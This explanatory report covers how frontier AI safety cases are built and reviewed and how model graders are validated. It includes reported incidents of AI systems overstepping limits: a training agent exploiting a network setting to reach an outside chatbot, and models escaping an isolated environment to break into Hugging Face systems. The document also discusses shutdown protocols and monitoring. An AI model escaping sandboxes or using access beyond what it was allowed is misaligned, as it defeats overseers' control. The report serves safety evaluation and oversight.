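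Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, work through an example whose top claim is that deploying an AI system doesn't pose unacceptable cyber risk. The developer breaks this into two claims: that the system wouldn't help attackers carry out conventional attacks, and that it poses no risk of new kinds of attack. The developer supports the second partly by claiming that it could take the system offline within seven days of detecting a new kind of attack.

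Suppose a safety rationale depends on the developer shutting the system down promptly once it is no longer safe, and the evidence is a successful test of the emergency protocol. The test supports the rationale only if it represented real conditions, so the argument must include that claim too. Barrett and colleagues call this a side-claim. Writing it down makes the step logically complete and gives reviewers a specific claim to challenge.

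A defeater is a specific reason why a step may fail. One defeater here is evidence that staff won't follow the protocol under pressure. Another is that attackers sometimes exploit a weakness for a long time before anyone notices, which undermines the claim that monitoring detects every new kind of attack within a day. The developer can refute a defeater, change the system or the argument to deal with it, or accept it as a remaining risk if it is minor. The case has failed if a serious defeater remains unresolved.

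### OpenAI adopts safety cases

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argues that developers should have to document safety in a structured way before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because AI is harder to analyze rigorously than aviation or nuclear power.

Under OpenAI's AI training safety guidelines, someone from another team looks for holes in the safety case, independently estimates the risk, and writes a dissent report, 卜 reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* for a Chinese business news site. The training team has to respond. Senior leaders, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the training run.

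Giving each reviewer a veto makes it easier to stop both unsafe and safe runs. Suppose each of three reviewers has an independent 30% chance of rejecting an unsafe run and a 10% chance of rejecting a safe one. If any one of them can veto a run, they would stop 66% of unsafe runs and 27% of safe ones. They would stop fewer unsafe runs if they all relied on the same briefing.

In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* introduced safety cases and required a review before a model moves from research to staff use and again before its release. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), the reviews cover both the model and its safeguards. If the evidence is insufficient, OpenAI may stop training or withhold the release.

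### Four ways to review a case

The simplest method is for experts to read the whole case and give an overall judgment. They can notice that an important danger is missing, which a fixed list can't guarantee. But an overall judgment doesn't show which steps the experts checked, and a fluent document may impress them, just as padded peer reviews impressed raters.

A checklist makes reviewers examine the same points. It is good for catching omissions, such as a missing emergency plan, but it is much easier to check whether each claim cites evidence than whether the evidence supports the claim.

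In a structured search for defeaters, reviewers look for reasons why each step of the argument might fail. Barrett and colleagues recommend explicitly asking reviewers to find flaws and including people from outside the company, because developers have blind spots about their own systems. They suggest that developers then prioritize defeaters by how likely each is to hold up, how much it would weaken the argument, and how much work it would take to resolve.

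The number of defeaters, or doubts raised against a safety case, is a poor score for both the challenger and the case. A challenger could list twenty trivial doubts, and a case may have no recorded defeaters because nobody seriously challenged it. Auditing games can measure whether auditors find a fault because the researchers planted it, but nobody has a complete list of the flaws in a real safety case.

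Outsiders also need access to the evidence. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said outside researchers evaluating safety would get "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot program appears much more restrictive. A challenger who can't see how the developer ran a test will have trouble showing that the test was unrepresentative.

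The fourth method is to give each step a probability and calculate an overall confidence, which also helps reviewers see which doubts matter most.

### A complete document with an unsupported claim

Suppose the main claim of a safety case is that if an AI agent gets onto the internet during training, the developer will stop it before it does any harm. A reviewer uses a checklist to see whether the case states its main claim, lists the dangers, cites evidence, describes the monitoring and reports a test of the emergency stop. The case meets every item, including the last, with 50 tests in which the agent stopped within 35 seconds.

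But those tests measured time from the order to stop. The case contains no evidence about how long it takes to notice a breach and decide to act, so the agent could do a great deal of harm before the 35 seconds begin.

An incident at OpenAI shows how large this gap can be. 日本時事新聞 reports that on September 20, 2026, an agent in training exploited a network setting to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began checking three minutes later, but it took two and a half hours to stop the work. OpenAI can now stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, but this shortens only the last part of such a delay. It also stops work automatically when monitoring detects internet access, which addresses the wait for a decision.

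Adding an item for the time from breach to stop would fix the checklist for this case, but the next document may have a different gap, as with incomplete rubrics. A more general item, whether the main claim could be false even if all the evidence were true, would cover both gaps, but checking it requires a search for defeaters.

The better defense of checklists is that graders should use them only to reject documents. An expert absorbed in a clever argument might not notice that the emergency plan is missing, but a grader with a checklist can catch the omission with little effort. A complete document then goes to a reviewer who looks for flaws in its argument.

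### Putting numbers on confidence

Confidence falls quickly when a claim depends on many steps. Barrett and colleagues looked at a fragment of the cyberattack case with seven components, all of which had to hold. If the components are independent and reviewers are 95% confident in each, confidence in the whole is

$$0.95^7 \approx 0.70$$

Reaching 95% confidence overall requires about 99.3% confidence in each of the seven components. Adding up the doubts instead gives almost the same requirement, since seven doubts of 0.7% total 4.9%. The researchers expect such high confidence to be very hard to justify when a component depends on a forecast, such as whether executives would shut down a profitable system. A full safety case has many more components, so each would need even higher confidence to reach the same total.

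Independent arguments for the same claim, by contrast, reduce the chance that its support fails. If either of two arguments would be enough, and each has an independent 10% chance of failing, both fail only 1% of the time. The 1% figure doesn't hold if the arguments share an assumption, for example if both rely on the same monitoring system.

A developer can also raise its confidence by making a weaker claim. It might be 60% confident that its system poses no cyber risk, but 95% confident that the chance of a billion-dollar attack is below 2%. So graders should compare confidence figures only between cases that make the same claim.

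Barrett and colleagues warn that confidence ratings can vary greatly between assessors. People who rated peer reviews in the NeurIPS experiment also often disagreed. For a safety case, rating each step is more useful than giving an overall figure because it shows reviewers where they disagree. If two reviewers agree on six steps but give the emergency test 60% and 95%, they know to investigate that test.

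To make the ratings more reproducible, Barrett and colleagues tried replacing the experts with 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, an older language model, in roles such as economist and policy analyst. They used a version of the Delphi method for combining expert opinions. Each copy estimated a probability, received a summary of all the answers and estimated again, for up to five rounds. The final figure gave more weight to copies whose answers changed least between rounds.

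On 100 forecasting questions with known outcomes, the panel was better calibrated than the human forecasters on Metaculus, a forecasting website. When forecasts are well calibrated, events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. But a panel could be well calibrated by giving every event the same average probability, which wouldn't help anyone tell a strong step from a weak one. Copies of one model probably also share many errors, whatever roles they play. Their disagreement may still be useful. The panel tended to be wrong more often when the copies' answers varied widely, though this result narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.053).

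### Why a clean record proves little

The cyberattack case also relies on history. Its argument is that no new kind of attack has ever caused more than $1 billion of damage within seven days of detection, so an AI-enabled one won't either. This inference needs a side-claim that future attacks will resemble past ones, which is doubtful if AI changes what attackers can do.

Even when conditions stay the same, a short record without accidents is weak evidence. Suppose a system is equally likely to be safe, with a 0.1% chance of a serious accident each month, or dangerous, with a 2% chance. The safe system would get through a year without an accident 98.8% of the time, and the dangerous one 78.5% of the time. After a clean year, the probability that the system is safe is

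$$\frac{0.988}{0.988 + 0.785} \approx 0.56$$

Barrett and colleagues describe one way to weigh evidence, which is to subtract the claim's probability before the evidence from its probability afterward. Here the clean year raises the claim's probability by only 6 percentage points.

The absence of accidents is weak evidence that a system is safe, and even weaker evidence that a particular rationale is correct. OpenAI uses several layers of protection so that one can fail without causing harm. If an agent gets out of its sandbox but monitoring stops it, no accident happens, even though the argument that the sandbox was secure was wrong. The system may also not have faced a serious test yet. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped an isolated environment during a security evaluation and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI concluded that isolation alone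 can't contain highly capable models. A rationale written in June that relied on the lack of earlier escapes would have given no warning of this.

### Scoring forecasts later

Some claims inside a rationale do eventually have an outcome. "The system is safe" is too vague to score, but "there is a 90% chance that staff will take the model offline within a day in an unannounced drill next month" isn't. The usual measure is the Brier score, the average squared gap between forecasts and outcomes:

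$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(f_i - o_i)^2$$

Here $f_i$ is the forecast probability, and $o_i$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. The 90% forecast scores $(0.9 - 0)^2 = 0.81$ if the drill fails and 0.01 if it succeeds. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

Under a proper scoring rule, forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe, so a developer can't expect to gain by exaggerating its confidence. The rule also penalizes a forecaster who gives every event the average probability, which a calibration test alone would not do.

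A forecast can be scored only if it has a deadline and a result that someone will observe. The decision it informs must also leave the predicted event possible. If a company cancels a release after reading a forecast that the release would lead to harm, nobody can find out whether the forecast was right.

The Brier score is nearly useless for rare disasters. Suppose an event has a 1% chance of happening. A forecaster who correctly answers 1% has an expected score of 0.0099, and one who answers 0% has an expected score of 0.0100. Telling them apart would take a very large number of comparable forecasts.

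Reviewers can learn more from a developer's predictions about frequent events, such as drill results, missed alerts and scores on the next safety test, than from its predictions about rare ones. If the developer is often wrong about frequent events, reviewers have a good reason to doubt its other estimates. A record of accurate predictions is less conclusive, because staff who follow the protocol in a drill may still hesitate in an emergency that would cost the company money.

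## How can a scoring method be tested?

Researchers usually test a scoring method by checking whether its scores agree with experts' judgments. This check can miss serious weaknesses, because an ordinary sample contains few convincing false claims and few true findings that nobody had listed in advance. Researchers can add such cases and see how the scores change. If they plan to select outputs by score, they also need to check that the selected outputs are better.

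### Agreement beyond chance

Suppose an expert and a model grader each decide whether to accept 100 critiques, and they agree on 90. If each accepts 90 of the 100, they would agree on most critiques even if both chose at random. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of critiques on which the expert and the grader agree, and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance, given how often each one accepts. Of 100 critiques, both accept 85, both reject 5, and each rejects 5 that the other accepts, so $p_o$ is 0.90. Chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.82, so kappa is 0.08/0.18, or 0.44. The grader rejects only half of the critiques that the expert rejects.

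Kappa is hard to interpret when one label is very rare. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), model graders looked for rule violations by coding agents. Gemini 3 Flash had a kappa of 0.85 with human labels for violations involving reading files, but −0.01 and −0.02 for two rare kinds of violation. The paper attributes the negative values largely to rarity, since a few disagreements can push kappa below zero even when raw agreement is high. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) therefore also reports raw agreement.

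*Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) reports raw agreement and two other measures instead of kappa. One of these is PABAK, which for two labels equals $2p_o - 1$, where $p_o$ is raw agreement. PABAK can be high even when a grader misses every violation the expert found. If an expert and a grader each flag two of 100 outputs, with no overlap, they agree on 96% and PABAK is 0.92. Kappa is −0.02, which correctly indicates a problem, but two violations are too few to judge the grader. A better remedy than reporting kappa is to add more violations to the test set and report how many the grader finds.

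Correlation has a different weakness, because it doesn't show whether a grader is too harsh or too lenient overall. A grader that scores every critique 20 points higher than the experts do still correlates perfectly with them. In *Judge's Verdict* (2025), 36 of 54 model graders had a correlation of at least 0.80 with people, but only 27 of those also met the paper's kappa-based standard for human-like agreement.

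Good overall agreement with human graders can also hide poor agreement on a single criterion. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) tested three graders on replies to users who showed signs of psychosis. The graders' overall kappas with the human consensus ranged from 0.56 to 0.75, but their kappas on single criteria ranged from 0.34 to 1.00.

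### When experts disagree

Disagreement among experts limits how often any grader can agree with them. Suppose each expert labels critiques correctly 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent. A perfect grader would agree with a given expert only 80% of the time. Two experts would agree with each other 68% of the time, as would an expert and an equally accurate grader.

Researchers test a grader by comparing how closely it agrees with experts to how closely the experts agree with each other. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), five experts labeled the same items, which gave ten kappas, one measuring the agreement between each pair of experts. The paper compares the grader's kappa with the range of those ten and gives a confidence interval so that readers don't overinterpret small differences.

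Experts may also disagree because more than one label is reasonable. If an expert thinks both "helpful" and "unhelpful" could fit a critique but has to pick one, the label doesn't record that uncertainty. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) recommends letting raters select every label they consider reasonable. In a case study on toxic comments, the grader chosen using the usual agreement measures performed as much as 34% worse than the one chosen using the paper's alternative. The size of that gap is uncertain because the original raters had picked single labels, so the researchers had to assume which other labels the raters would have accepted.

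Collecting more ratings per item also helps. In simulations by Guerdan and colleagues, collecting three ratings per item instead of one improved the choice of grader more than changing the agreement measure did. With one rating per item, about 30% of decisions to allow or block an output differed from those the full population of raters would have made.

### Can a model replace one annotator?

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turn the comparison with experts into a yes-or-no test. It needs at least three annotators and usually 50 to 100 items. Suppose the annotators are Ann, Ben and Carla:

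1. Leave out Ann. For each item, check whether her label or the model's is closer to Ben's and Carla's.
2. Test statistically whether the model does at least as well as Ann, with some allowance because a model is cheaper.
3. Repeat with Ben and then Carla left out. The model passes if it succeeds against at least half of the annotators.

The allowance for experts is 20 percentage points, so a model can pass even if it does somewhat worse than the people it would replace. On nine of ten datasets, at least one model passed with some form of prompt. But results varied within datasets. On photos of skin lesions, all the models passed for color-related features but struggled with asymmetry and irregular borders.

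This test requires the same people to label all the items, which is often impractical for long critiques. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes that requirement. It repeatedly draws a random sample of items with three human labels each, replaces one of them with the model's label, and measures how much agreement changes. The model passes if, in at least 95% of the samples, agreement falls by no more than a tenth of the human disagreement. For example, if human agreement is 0.6 on a scale where 1 is complete agreement, disagreement is 0.4, so agreement may fall by at most 0.04.

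The researchers tested 18 models on 20 datasets, using each model only on kinds of data it could handle. Models passed in 71 of the 201 pairings of model and dataset, or 95 when each used its best prompt. The test often needed only about 100 items. One image dataset had known right answers, so the researchers could check the test's verdicts. On that dataset, eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average person passed, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did.

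The test becomes unreliable when people barely agree, because the permitted loss grows with their disagreement. In simulations, a model that answered at random sometimes passed when human agreement was below 0.1, so Omar and colleagues recommend the test only when agreement is at least 0.2. Agreement between experts who label critiques can be close to that limit. In the study by Kim and colleagues, the kappa for correctness was 0.28.

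Like any measure of agreement, the test also can't detect mistakes that the model shares with the annotators.

### Changing one thing at a time

Researchers can also test a scorer by changing one thing in an output and scoring it again. They often know which way the score should move even when they don't know the right score. The table shows four changes to a good critique that test how a scorer handles many valid answers.

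| Change | What the score should do | Methods most at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Swap in an equally good critique about a different bug | Stay about the same | Comparison with one reference, or a forced choice between two critiques |
| Insert a false claim | Fall | Recall against a reference, or revision by a model strong enough to ignore the claim |
| Repeat, reorder or reword its points | Not rise | Precision that counts repeated claims, or overall judgments by people or models |
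| Add a true finding that the reference lacks | Earn credit | Precision or recall against a reference |

A scorer that gives every critique 7 out of 10 would pass any test in which the score shouldn't change, so researchers also need tests in which it should.

For the swap, experts first have to find pairs of equally good critiques that raise different bugs. The two scores in a pair should differ by less than the drop that a serious false claim causes. The rainbow questions in *RewardBench 2* apply the same principle to short answers. Good results on those questions don't guarantee good results on critiques, where the scorer also has to recognize that two different bugs are equally serious.

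Inserting errors can reveal flaws in graders that look accurate on ordinary samples. In *MAWILE*, Hassell, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues (2026) had language models make controlled changes to tasks, answers and grading instructions. DeepSeek-V4-Flash correctly judged 98% of the original math solutions. When the changes should have turned a pass into a fail, it changed its verdict only 49% of the time if one model wrote the changes and 68% if another did. A model also checked the changes, so some may have been less harmful than intended.

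Scoring claim by claim seems to make graders more sensitive to false claims. In *Can We Trust the Judges?*, Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues (2026) took 100 reference answers and made four increasingly false versions of each. For one answer, the first version changed July 4, 1776 to August 5, 1776, and later versions changed more facts. They measured how closely each method's scores followed the order of the versions, where −1 is a perfect result. Llama 3.3 70B reached −0.86 when it gave each answer an overall score, and −0.94 when it split the answers into claims and a smaller model checked each claim.

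Both methods had the reference answer, so access to it doesn't explain the difference. But every version closely followed the reference except for the altered facts. The experiment therefore shows that claim-level scoring detects errors well, but it doesn't test whether the method fairly scores valid answers that make different points from the reference.

Padding needs careful design because extra detail can improve a critique. *BabelJudge* (2026) avoids this problem by repeating existing sentences, which makes the text longer and worse. It also shuffles sentences, but that can make an explanation incoherent. For a critique, it is safer to reorder the complaints and keep each one intact.

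A grader's scores can also change when the text hasn't, so researchers need to score each original several times. Hassell and colleagues found that Gemma 3 4B changed its verdict less than 1% of the time when it compared the same two answers again, and 14% to 16% of the time after changes that shouldn't have mattered. GPT-5.6 Luna changed its verdict 10.5% of the time after such changes, but about half of that may be ordinary variation, because it also changed its verdict on about 5% of unchanged pairs.

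Even a text's spacing can affect how reliably it is graded. In *Judge Reliability Harness*, Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026) tested four graders on small sets of texts, changing the wording, length, or layout, for example by adding blank lines. No grader was reliable on every set. Layout changes reduced reliability the most in two of the three sets where they were tested. Each test had only about ten texts, so one mistake changed a grader's result by about ten percentage points.

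A finding that isn't in the reference is hard to test, because someone has to establish whether it is true. *Tree-of-Concerns* examined 100 of its system's criticisms that matched nothing in the reference. The researchers judged that 40 described a real limitation more specifically than the reference did, and another 27 were plausibly valid. A system with 100 matched criticisms and 100 like these would have a precision of 50% if every unmatched one counted as wrong, and 84% if those 67 counted as right. The researchers were judging their own system, so the second figure could be too high.

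A longer reference leaves fewer true findings unlisted. *PRISM* (2026) builds one by combining the flaws that different reviewers raised and checking each against the paper. It gives critical flaws twice the weight of minor ones. The combined list still misses any flaw that none of the reviewers noticed.

Researchers can also create an unlisted finding by removing a confirmed fault from the reference. They then score two versions of a critique, one that mentions the fault and one that doesn't. If mentioning it lowers the score, the scorer is penalizing a true finding.

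### Choosing the best of many

A scorer that passes these tests may still be poor at choosing among outputs. In a selection test, a critic writes many critiques of the same program, the scorer picks one, and independent evidence shows how good that one is. The evidence could be an expert's judgment, a planted bug or the result of running the code. Researchers repeat this with more critiques to choose from. The results might look like this:

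| Critiques to choose from | Scorer's average score for its pick | Share of picks that experts approve |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55 | 50% |
| 4 | 68 | 62% |
| 16 | 77 | 66% |
| 64 | 84 | 58% |

The scorer's average rises with the number of critiques because it always picks the one it scores highest, so that column doesn't measure quality. The experts' approval rises at first and then falls. With 64 critiques to choose from, the scorer is more likely to pick one that it has mistakenly scored too high, as in the earlier example of a rare output with an inflated score.

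If experts label all $m$ critiques of a program, researchers can calculate the expected quality of the pick for any smaller number $n$. They sort the critiques from the lowest score to the highest and let $q_i$ be the quality of the one in position $i$:

$$Q(n) = \sum_{i=n}^{m} \frac{\binom{i-1}{n-1}}{\binom{m}{n}}\, q_i$$

The fraction is the chance that critique $i$ has the highest score in a random group of $n$. Labeling only the selected critiques requires fewer labels but gives noisier results.

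A scorer can fail this test even if it ranks systems correctly. Suppose critic A's critiques are always 10 points better than critic B's, and the scorer's errors have a standard deviation of 20 points. On a single program, the scorer gives A's critique the higher score only about 64% of the time. Over 100 programs, A's average score is higher more than 99.9% of the time. Averaging over programs doesn't help with selection, because selection compares critiques of a single program.

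A high correlation across a whole dataset can also be misleading. Some programs are easy to critique, so most critiques of them are good and get high scores. This raises the correlation but doesn't help anyone choose between two critiques of the same program.

Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, measured this effect on 5,000 chatbot prompts with four answers each. GPT-5's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores overall, but only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. To measure how useful the scores were for selection, Landesberg calculated

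$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{quality of the scorer's picks} - \text{quality of random picks}}{\text{quality of the best outputs} - \text{quality of random picks}}$$

GPT-5 recovered 21% of the possible improvement. It picked the best answer 31.6% of the time, compared with about 25% for random choice. One reason it did not do better is that it used only about 20 different scores, and two answers to the same prompt tied about two-thirds of the time. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) also found widespread ties when graders rated answers one at a time. When the graders rated the same answer repeatedly, at least one in five ratings differed from the most common one.

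Comparing answers directly can work better than scoring them separately. Landesberg found that, on 7,000 pairs of answers, recovery rose from 21% with separate scores to 61% when GPT-5 compared the two answers. But 500 of the pairs were easy ones with a deliberately bad answer, and the gains were less consistent in a stricter test with four answers.

### A test plan for a critique scorer

Suppose a company wants a model grader to choose among critiques of its code. It collects 100 programs like those the grader will be used on. Thirty have planted bugs, 20 have no serious bug that experts could find, and 50 are ordinary programs not selected for their faults. Two critics each write a critique of every program. The company uses half the programs to adjust the grader's instructions and keeps the other half for the final test.

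Three engineers label every point in the critiques without seeing the grader's scores. They can decide whether a point is correct, then whether a correct point is significant, and then whether a significant point has enough evidence, which is the order Kim and colleagues used. If the 200 critiques average four points each, each engineer labels 800 points, for a total of 2,400 sets of labels. At three minutes per point, that takes each engineer 40 hours.

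The engineers also need a rule for uncertain points. Liu and colleagues had a model check reviewers' claims. It could call a claim refuted only if it quoted at least eight consecutive words from the paper under review, and software verified the quote. It could call a criticism valid only after listing at least three terms it had searched for. If unsure, it had to answer "unclear". For code, an engineer could refute a reported crash by running the program on the input said to cause it.

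The company then calculates kappa for each of the three questions and counts the critiques that both the engineers and the grader reject. It can use the test by Omar and colleagues to decide whether the grader could replace one engineer. Critiques of the same program aren't independent, so the company should resample whole programs.

For the paired tests, it takes 50 critiques from the final half whose points are all correct, and makes five versions of each:

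- one with an added false claim
- one that repeats a point in new words
- one with its points in a different order
- one that rewords the whole critique
- one with an added true point that the grader's reference lacks

True points can come from another critique of the same program, since the engineers have already checked them. The company also compares different critiques that the engineers consider equally good.

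A person should check every altered version. When Dev and colleagues had a model insert violations into records of AI agents' work, people had to edit 14 of the 16 records. The grader also scores each original three times to show how much its scores vary when the text stays the same. Even 50 altered versions give only a rough estimate of the detection rate. If the score falls after 45 of the 50 false claims, the true rate could be from about 79% to 96%.

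For the selection test, a critic writes 64 critiques of each of the 50 programs in the final half. The grader picks one critique per program from 1, 4, 16 and then all 64, which gives at most 200 picks to check. A held-out grader judges those picks. It should be a model from a different family and have information the first grader lacks, such as test results and descriptions of the planted bugs. Engineers check a random sample of its judgments.

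The company must not use the held-out grader to adjust the first grader or to choose between versions of it. If it compares ten versions and keeps the one that does best according to the held-out grader, that version may have come out ahead because of the held-out grader's mistakes. The company would then need new programs and a new held-out grader for the final test.
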